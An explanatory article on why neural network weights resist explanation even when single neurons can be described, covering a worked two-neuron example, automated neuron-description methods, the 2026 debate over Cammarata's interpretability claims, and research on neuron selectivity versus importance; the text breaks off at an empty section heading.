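# Why the weights of neural networks resist explanation even when individual neurons can be tied to input features

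## What a trained network consists of, and three questions about it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through layers of small calculating units. Such networks can recognise faces, translate between languages and, in the case of large language models, write text and code. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and a measure of error, but they don't write the rules for doing these tasks. Instead, an automatic procedure called training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the error is small. These strengths, called weights, contain whatever the network has learned.

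Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally. For many individual units in a large network, researchers can now name the kind of input that switches the unit on, such as French text or a curved edge in a picture. They are much worse at explaining how all the weights together produce the network's behaviour. Knowing what switches each unit on isn't enough to explain this, and a network with only two units in its middle layer can show why.

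### Units, weights and activations

A unit takes in some numbers x1 to xn, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with one further number b, the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

It then applies a fixed non-linear function f to the sum z. The result, a = f(z), is the unit's activation. The simplest choice of f, and perhaps the most common (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A ReLU unit "fires" when its activation is above zero.

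Take a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. The inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.87, and ReLU leaves it at 0.87. Other inputs would give another activation, while the weights and the bias would stay as they are. Weights belong to the network and activations belong to the network's run on one particular input, a difference that matters a good deal later on. (The bias counts as a weight too. One can treat it as the weight on a dummy input that always equals 1.)

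Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A neuron here means one hidden unit with its own non-linear output. A layer's weights form a matrix W, in which each entry links one input to one unit, and the layer computes h = f(Wx + b).

Without the function f, there would be little to explain. Two layers with no f between them compute W2(W1·x), which equals (W2·W1)x, a single layer with different weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this holds for any number of layers. You could therefore multiply all the matrices together and get one table showing the effect of every input on every output. With ReLU as f, one table is not enough, because the set of neurons that output zero changes from input to input, and the table changes with it.

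### Two neurons, three behaviours

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single unit of the kind then in use cannot tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A layered network can. The following version comes from a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, by way of Jurafsky and Martin. Two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and they feed two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

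We can easily give a complete description of what makes these neurons fire. h1 fires if any input is on, and its value is the number of inputs that are on. h2 is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise.

An output unit then multiplies h1 and h2 by one weight each and sums the results. The last three columns of the table give the output for three choices of those two weights.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | h1 − h2 | h2 alone |
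|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With output weights 1 and −2, the network computes "exactly one". With 1 and −1 it computes "at least one", and with 0 and 1 it computes "both". The three networks behave differently because their output weights differ. Their hidden neurons have the same activations on every possible input, so any description of what makes those neurons fire, however precise, is the same for all three.

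Different hidden neurons can also produce the same behaviour. A network with hidden neurons g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and output g1 + g2 also computes "exactly one", but g1 fires only when x1 is on by itself, and g2 only when x2 is. Someone who knew the network's behaviour perfectly could not tell which pair of neurons it had.

One way to find out how a neuron affects the output is ablation, which means switching off part of a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) places it among causal interventions, in which the experimenter overwrites an activation while the network runs and observes the effect. Ablation usually sets the activation to zero. When both inputs are on, setting h2 to zero raises the output of the "exactly one" network from 0 to 2 and that of the "at least one" network from 1 to 2, but lowers that of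 the "both" network from 1 to 0. So the same neuron, with the same description, lowers the output in the first two networks and is the only thing raising it in the third.

In this small network, ablation recovers the output weight of h2 exactly (it is the change with its sign reversed: −2, −1 and 1) because there are no other neurons between h2 and the output. In a deeper network, removing an activation changes later neurons, which in turn change others, and the final change in the output combines all of these effects.

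### How training sets the weights

Jurafsky and Martin give the weights in their example. In real networks, training finds the weights, and it requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

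Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it calculates the slope for every weight, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight slightly downhill. Because the loss appears only at the end of the network, finding the slopes for earlier layers requires backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, working backwards from the loss.

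We can work out one training step of the two-neuron network by hand. We train the "at least one" network, whose output weights are 1 and −1, to compute "exactly one". We keep the input weights fixed and use the squared error, summed over the four possible inputs, as the loss. The network's only error is that it outputs 1 instead of 0 when x1 and x2 are both on. The slope for each output weight is twice the error times the activation of its neuron, so it is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for h1 and 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for h2. Moving each weight downhill by a tenth of its slope changes the weights to 0.6 and −1.2.

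That step fixes the faulty case, since 2 × 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, but in the two cases with a single input on, the output drops from 1 to 0.6. The next step therefore raises the weight of h1 back up to 0.76, which makes the first case wrong again. After a hundred such steps, the two weights are within a hundredth of 1 and −2. Nobody chose −2, and nothing in the procedure specified that one neuron should cancel another. The weights settled where the errors on the four inputs no longer changed them.

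Real training starts all the weights at small random values and adjusts them together, so the final weights depend partly on the starting ones. Many other sets of weights would work equally well. For example, doubling the incoming weights of h1 and halving its output weight gives a network that behaves identically. Even for a single unit that computes "both", Jurafsky and Martin note that the weights they print are one set out of infinitely many.

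### The three questions

It is now possible to pull apart three questions that talk of "understanding a network" tends to run together.

What makes this neuron fire? Neuron h2 fires when both inputs are on. An answer like this is a neuron description. It relates the neuron to a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents.

How do the weights turn such firings into behaviour? In the "exactly one" network, h1 passes on the number of inputs that are on, and h2 subtracts 2 when that number reaches 2. This is a weight-level explanation because it covers every input the network can receive and uses the output weights, which no neuron description includes.

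How did training arrive at these weights? The answer here describes the wrong output, the slopes and the hundred steps. A training explanation like this accounts for a network by its data, architecture, objective and learning rule. It can be entirely correct without telling the reader what h2 is for.

Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish between describing what causes a single component to activate and describing what its activation causes. They would prefer a description to cover both. In the two-neuron network, knowing both for each neuron means knowing practically everything about the network. It is much less clear whether this remains true with many layers and many thousands of neurons.

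The phrase "feature attribution" causes some confusion here because it usually means scoring the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, for their effect on the network's output. Well-known methods include integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, which Sharkey and colleagues trace to the question of why a model made one particular decision. Researchers who tie a neuron to an input feature are trying to explain the neuron rather than the output.

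An input's scores for the two targets can have opposite signs. When both inputs are on in the "exactly one" network, switching x1 off lowers h1 from 2 to 1 and h2 from 1 to 0, so x1 was contributing to both neurons. It also raises the output from 0 to 1, so x1 was lowering the output. Both scores are right, but relating them requires the output weights.

### From nine weights to trillions

The two-neuron network has nine weights, counting biases. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which have more kinds of parts, but one of those parts has almost the same structure as the two-neuron network.

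A transformer begins by turning each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing. Each layer reads from it through a matrix of weights, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix. At any point, the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers so far have added.

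A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, which lets a word near the end of a paragraph depend on a name at the beginning. MLP layers work on each token separately and have the same structure as the example above, with weights leading in, a row of neurons, and weights leading out. In a transformer, "neuron" means a hidden unit of an MLP layer. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token that might come next.

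The biggest difference in a transformer is what lies downstream of a neuron. h1 has a single output weight, while a transformer neuron has one for each dimension of the stream, and every later layer can read its output there. Many neurons also share the stream. Elhage and colleagues give four neurons per dimension as typical for a single MLP layer, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. This crowding is one reason to expect superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions.

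In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-weight system (Reuters, *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, 2026). 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to how Moonshot trained the model, gives the count as 2.78 trillion weights. The model has 896 "experts", separate blocks with weights of their own, and sends each token through only 16 of them, so about 104 billion weights take part in processing any one token. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the weights fills about 5.56 terabytes. A person reading one weight per second would need about 88,000 years to read them all.

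Anyone can start studying an "open-weight" model, because its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot offers the weights of K3 to everyone for download in its release notice, *Kimi K3开放日* (月之暗面). Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported a similar release from a French company in October. With the weights and enough computing power, a researcher can run the model on any text, record every activation, ablate any neuron and run it again, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to brains.

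Complete access to a network has not been enough to explain how it works. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote that they had a complete description of networks that classify images or play Go, including every weight and elementary operation, and could run any experiment on them. Still, neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. Those networks had millions of weights, but fewer than a hundred lines of code were enough to define one that could learn the task. This contrast led Lillicrap and Kording to argue for explaining the training instead. Six years later, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

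For the two-neuron network, the list of weights is nearly the explanation, because a reader can keep nine numbers in mind and see the −2 cancel the 2. The list for K3 is just as complete, but no one can read it that way, so the difficulty cannot be missing data.

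## How a neuron is tied to an input feature, and how well it works

The two-neuron network has only four possible inputs, so trying all four gives a complete description of h1 and h2. A language model accepts more texts than any computer could run through it, so researchers describe a neuron from a sample of inputs, or from inputs they construct. They then have to find out whether the description holds for inputs they haven't tried.

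### Collecting the inputs that fire a neuron most

The simplest method is to run a large number of images or passages through the network, record how strongly the neuron fires on each, and look at the ten or twenty that activate it most. If these are all passages in French, the researcher labels the neuron "French text".

Describing a neuron by the inputs that activate it most can go wrong even in the two-neuron network. h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 fires only when both are on, but both neurons activate most strongly when x1 and x2 are on together. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would give them the same description. The researcher could tell them apart by a weaker activation, the 1 that h1 outputs when a single input is on.

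Top lists also revealed the field's best-known puzzle, which is that some neurons fire on several kinds of input that seem unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, neuron 55 in layer 4e fires on cat faces and on the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) made it a standard example. For years the leading explanation was superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons because the network has too few to give each feature its own.

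### Synthesising an input by gradient ascent

A top list shows what accompanies a strong activation, which may not be what causes it. If every sheep in the dataset stands on grass, the list can't tell a sheep neuron from a grass neuron. Building an input from scratch gets round this. Gradient ascent does so by turning training round: the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The procedure starts from random noise, uses backpropagation to find the slope of the neuron's activation for every pixel, and moves each pixel slightly uphill. It is looking for the input

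x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λ·R(x) ]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on the input x. R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ wildly, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With a step size η, each step is

x ← x + η·∇x [ a(x) − λ·R(x) ]

The result depends heavily on the penalty. With λ at zero, the search often ends in noise that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. A heavier penalty gives recognisable pictures, but some of what people recognise in them comes from R rather than the neuron. The search can't distinguish h1 from h2 either, because it only maximises activation. If both inputs must stay between 0 and 1, it ends at x1 = x2 = 1 for both neurons.

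The method suits images because a pixel's brightness can change by small amounts. Tokens are discrete, so researchers usually need another way to construct inputs for language models.

### Network Dissection

Top lists and synthesised pictures both leave a person to look at the result and put a name to it. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replaced that person in *Network Dissection* (2017) with a collection of images in which people had already marked, pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appears. In an image network such as InceptionV1, the same neuron runs at every position in the picture, so its activations form a grid, the activation map. The method compares this map with the marked regions:

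1. Run all the images and find the threshold T that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. In each image, enlarge the activation map to full size and mark the region M where it exceeds T.
3. For each concept, compare M with the labelled region L across the whole dataset, using the "intersection over union": IoU = (area in both M and L) / (area in M or L or both).
4. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

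The pass mark of 0.04 is low because the threshold T leaves M covering only 0.5% of all pixels. A concept that covers 5% of them cannot score above 0.1, even if the neuron never fires outside it. Only a concept about as rare as M can score near 1. The score therefore depends on how common the concept is as well as how well the neuron matches it, and a different T would favour different concepts.

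With 1,200 labels to choose from, a neuron's best match may also be due to chance. As a baseline, Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced a layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, and these mixtures matched far fewer concepts. So the individual neurons were special in some way, at least in those networks. The fixed list of labels is a more serious limitation, because a neuron that responds to an unlabelled shape gets either no concept or the nearest wrong one.

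### Descriptions written by a language model

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the list with descriptions written by GPT-4. GPT-4 receives several passages that activate the neuron, with the activation written beside each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

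A description can be wrong even when its predictions correlate highly with a neuron's real activations, as with h1. The table lists h1's real activations and the predictions from two descriptions.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | predicted from "any input is on" | predicted from "both inputs are on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The description "any input is on" predicts exactly when h1 fires, but not how strongly. "Both inputs are on" is wrong for two of the three input combinations that make h1 fire. Yet both descriptions have a correlation of 0.82 with the real activations.

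Bills and colleagues ran their procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or higher. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. Cammarata started the project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an AI start-up.

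A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may have no short description, GPT-4 may have missed one that exists, or the predicting model may have applied a good description badly. Cammarata's later change of mind depends largely on which of these was most common.

Some of the trouble came from giving each neuron only one description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of language-model agents to write several. One agent lists everything that might make the neuron fire, another splits the list into single conditions, and a third groups the conditions by meaning. A fourth rewrites each group's description, using the scores of earlier attempts as feedback. The scores improve little after about five rounds.

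Liu and colleagues found about five groups of meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting raised the correlations by between 0.05 and 0.10, to final values from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model and layer. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions can account for, here between 15% and 44%. These figures apply only to the texts in each description's own group, all of which came from passages that fire the neuron strongly. They don't measure how well the whole set of descriptions would predict the neuron on ordinary text.

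### The interpretability illusion

Two years before the OpenAI project, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that a clear description of a neuron could be an accident of the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they studied BERT, a language model from Google. They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in several datasets, including Wikipedia, a collection of books, and questions from Quora. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme, but in another dataset the same neuron's top sentences had a different theme. Someone who used only one dataset would have described the neuron confidently but much too simply.

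Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of English sentences. The two-neuron network would have a similar problem if x1 and x2 always agreed in the data, so that the middle two rows of the table never occurred. "Any input is on" and "both inputs are on" would then each have a correlation of exactly 1 with h1. Testing on fresh examples from the same data wouldn't distinguish them, because those examples would lack the same rows.

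Weighted mixtures of neurons produced the same illusion, so abandoning single neurons does not remove it. Many researchers still moved to other units, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the poor fit of automated descriptions and their dependence on the dataset as two of the reasons.

### Cammarata's change of mind

Cammarata now blames most of this bad news on weak tools and on flaws in the networks that the field studied first. The main example is the cat-and-car neuron. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the essay, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined it. InceptionV1's training images included so many cats and dogs that gradient ascent tended to add whiskers and fur to the pictures it generated, and researchers had taken these as part of what the neuron detected.

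The team changed the penalties to keep the search close to the activations that real images produce. They also looked for what suppresses the neuron most, using the sum z because InceptionV1's neurons are ReLUs, whose activations stop at zero. Under the new interpretation, the neuron responds to a V shape. A fox's pointed face, a burst of flame and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

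The V-shape description correctly covers foxes and fireboats, which are neither cats nor cars, and this is evidence that it is better than the old one. But a broader description also rules out less, and you can keep broadening one until it covers every example you have. A more convincing test would be to collect V shapes, such as open books and the letter V, without first checking the neuron's response to them, and then measure how many activate it.

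Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99–100% are in the new version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to mix unrelated things, the small versions should have been the hardest to interpret.

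Holding size and data fixed makes this a fairly clean comparison, but the tools changed as well as the network. According to 高, the original InceptionV1 also looks much more interpretable with the new tools, so better architecture can't explain the whole jump in interpretability.

The essay's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-weight model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

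A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Each neuron in these models computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and outputs SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Because u can be negative, the activation can be too, and a neuron may respond to one thing with a large positive activation and to another with a large negative one. A neuron can therefore have a different job at each pole, so finding one main job at 90% of poles does not mean that 90% of neurons have only one.

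The figure also depends on how far down the list of activations the auditor goes. In Cammarata's examples, a "Titanic" neuron fires most strongly on the ship and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines, and a "Trump" neuron fires weakly on MAGA hats. The auditing software sometimes made mistakes too. It listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron, but these were often places where the next word was "boat", which the software missed because it checked only the preceding text. Counting only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons in the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises treating any single score as a rough guide.

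Cammarata argues that unlike things come to share a neuron through "recursive generalization". In his account, a neuron that fires on one thing starts, during training, to fire on related things, and then on things related to those. One neuron fired first on "iy", then also on "diy", and then also on "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy" and has nothing obvious in common with it.

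This explanation may fit too many cases. Almost any two things can be linked with enough intermediate steps, so a plausible chain drawn up afterwards is weak evidence. The order in which the neuron's responses appear is better evidence. If the explanation is right, copies of the network saved earlier in training should show the neuron firing on "diy" before it fires on "do it yourself". Cammarata says this pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons develop. A neuron that picked up two unrelated inputs at the same moment, with no intermediate steps linking them, would count against the explanation.

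It also affects the count of meanings per neuron. A researcher who groups texts by meaning, as Liu and colleagues do, would probably list "diy" and "iy" separately, while Cammarata sees one job with an offshoot. This may explain part of the gap between five meanings per neuron and one main job, though the models also differ.

For the same reason, the rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 does not measure progress. Between the two figures, the model changed from GPT-2 XL to a far larger and newer one, the unit from neurons to poles, and the test from correlation with real activations to a judgement about what belongs together. Any of these changes could have greatly affected the result.

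### Goodfire's measurements on one model

In November 2026 Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights. Like Kimi K3, the model is divided into experts and uses only some of them for each token.

The first experiment tests whether weak activations matter, because a description can ignore them if they don't. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token raises the model's loss by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2 would rise to 2.058, and the probability that the model gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6% on (geometric) average. The neurons that stay active differ from token to token, so this does not mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

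The 92.2% excludes the "shared expert", a block that processes every token and that the experiment in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) leaves unchanged. Each layer keeps the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for the token. Counting the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%. Models without experts need more, over a fifth even in the largest Gemma 3, and the number of neurons needed per token rises with model size.

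The division into experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A component called the router sends each token to particular experts, so an expert's neurons only receive tokens that have already been sorted. In two models with experts, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

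The basic finding holds despite this criticism. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and much less in between. A "mode" is a group of firings that play the same part in the model's computation, and most neurons have either a single mode or one that far outweighs the others. Some have more, such as a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare second mode for "Tornado". The grouping depends on what drives a neuron and what later neurons do with its output, not on whether the texts look alike to a reader.

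Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron. In one of several tests of these descriptions, called detection, a judge model reads the description and a passage and predicts whether the neuron will fire. The judge is right 95% of the time at distinguishing passages that make the neuron fire from random text.

The test is easy because the comparison passages are random. Almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from random ones, whether the neuron responds to the state, its mountains or place names in the American West. Passages about Utah would be a harder comparison. Even an accurate judge would also produce mostly false positives for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the judge would wrongly flag about fifty passages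 for each one it flagged correctly. Only about 2% of the flagged passages would be correct. The 95% accuracy shows that the descriptions have the right subject, but it is a poor guide to how well they would identify a neuron's firings in ordinary text.

The simulation test is more demanding. The experimenters ablate a neuron, which raises the loss. They then put back activations that a model has predicted, token by token, from the description alone, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. The result is 73% of a ceiling, the most damage that they count as restorable:

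recovered share = (loss after ablation − loss with predicted activations) / (loss after ablation − loss at the ceiling)

Unlike a correlation, this measure gives most weight to the tokens where the neuron affects the model most. A description would therefore score badly if it missed a small but important set of firings, but would lose little if it got a lot of harmless background activity wrong. The 73% applies only where activations are high, and it is a share of the ceiling, not of all the damage. If the ceiling were 80% of all the damage, for example, the descriptions would repair about 58% of the total.

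In the last test, a model uses the description to write new text that should make the neuron fire. These texts fired neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This test is the language-model counterpart of gradient ascent, and it is strong evidence that the descriptions identify something that causes the firing. It has the same limitation, since anyone could use the description "both inputs are on" to push h1 to its maximum.

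Together, the tests show that short descriptions capture much of what strongly activates this model's neurons. The descriptions are much less informative about weak activations. Tigges and colleagues note that description gets less precise as firing gets weaker, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the results still depend on which texts Goodfire used, and that an explanation is most valuable when a model receives unfamiliar input. The post proposes testing gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, and prompts designed to break a model's safeguards. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results are a good reason to run these tests, since a description that works on ordinary web text could fail on the inputs that worry safety researchers.

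### Reactions

The essay drew strong reactions in October, before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. 高 reports that roon, a researcher at OpenAI, called it an important moment in the history of science and thought that AI alignment could now become "normal science". According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work when OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

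*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three sceptical replies to the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the post misleads the public about the field's progress.

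Potts's objection was reasonable in October, when the case for language models rested on preliminary audits and an essay that its author called a working hypothesis. The November paper answers part of the objection with tests that the descriptions could have failed, but it doesn't directly test the 90% figure. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will test that figure directly.

Better scores for descriptions would not answer Hilton's objection, which is about how much of a model's working anyone can explain. Cammarata is instead counting the neuron poles that have an understandable main function, so both numbers could be right. Cammarata has also said that the news is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

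## Why a full list of neuron descriptions is not an account of the network

Even if researchers fixed the remaining faults in neuron descriptions, so that anyone could predict every neuron's activation from its description, the full list would not be an account of the network. It might seem to be one because what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream depends on the activations of its neurons. A reader could apparently predict the activations in the first layer, work out what that layer adds, and repeat this for each later layer until they had predicted the next token.

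Each neuron description ties a neuron directly to the input text and skips the layers in between, so even a full list doesn't show how one layer leads to the next. For example, a neuron near the end of a model might fire exactly when the correct next word is "John". That description predicts perfectly when the neuron fires, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at "John". It would be equally true of a network that computed the answer another way, just as two different pairs of hidden neurons could both compute "exactly one".

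Chaining also requires all the descriptions to work at the same time. The simulation test that Tigges and colleagues ran replaces one neuron's activations with predicted ones while the rest of the network runs normally. Suppose 10,000 predictions each put the same output score off by one unit. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel and the total is off by about 100. If they have a common cause, such as a describing model that misses irony, the total could be off by 10,000. One could test this directly by replacing every activation in a model with its predicted value and measuring how well the model still predicts text.

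### What a neuron adds when it fires

The weights leading out of a transformer neuron form a fixed vector w. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, the neuron adds its activation times this vector to the residual stream:

contribution = a(x)·w

As with the output weights of the two-neuron network, changing w would leave the neuron's description as it was.

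Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight language model from Meta. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated contexts: a prompt about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron activates does not include the word "John".

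The sign of the activation matters too. Like the Qwen neurons, this neuron multiplies a gate, SiLU(g), by a second sum u. Whenever the gate is open, the activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w. Someone who looked up w in the weights without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron pushes the model away from "John".

This neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output has a single obvious function. Shone and Dunlap think this is common. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence in favour of neurons, but the test only counts concepts contributed at the same time. A neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another and still pass.

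Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a label such as "adds John" usually applies in other layers too. A fact can be readable even when it is spread over many neurons. To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

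The second part of the work tests whether it is useful to know both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons on both criteria and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, which is good evidence that the labels for the outputs are right.

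Adding an output column therefore improves the list and repairs part of the argument for chaining. But "adds John" describes only a neuron's direct effect. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so few later layers can change what the neuron wrote. A neuron in layer 3 writes to a stream that almost thirty more layers will read, and their weights determine how its contribution affects the output.

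### Selective neurons and important neurons

A list of descriptions also doesn't show which neurons the network relies on. People who study image classifiers have argued about this since 2018, when Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), compared how selective a neuron is with how much damage its removal does. Class selectivity measures how strongly a neuron prefers one class of picture:

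selectivity = (μ1 − μrest) / (μ1 + μrest)

Here μ1 is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μrest is its average activation on all the other classes. The score is 1 for a neuron that fires only for one class and 0 for one that fires equally for all of them.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated the units one at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so the neurons that were easiest to label tended to matter less. Almost all of the correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers there was no relationship. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and might even harm performance.

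Bolei Zhou, who had worked on Network Dissection, replied with colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that ablating one neuron hardly affects average accuracy, but found that it often severely reduces accuracy on a few classes. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, for example, a drop from 80% to zero on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points.

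Selectivity was only slightly better at predicting damage to individual classes. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.22 between a neuron's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy on any one class, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

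Part of the disagreement may come from ablation itself. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one has no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), argued that such redundancy makes single ablations misleading. They also objected that ablating a trained network can't show whether it needed to learn selective neurons. They therefore added a term to the training objective that made networks more or less selective, and concluded that selectivity was harmful. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) complicates that conclusion with evidence that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data).

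These experiments concern only class selectivity in image classifiers. A neuron that detects curved edges can have an excellent description without preferring any class, so a low selectivity score doesn't make a neuron unexplainable. The experiments do show that a clear label is weak evidence that a neuron is important. Someone with a complete list of labels would still have to intervene in the network to find out which neurons could be removed without harming its performance.

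### Descriptions of random networks

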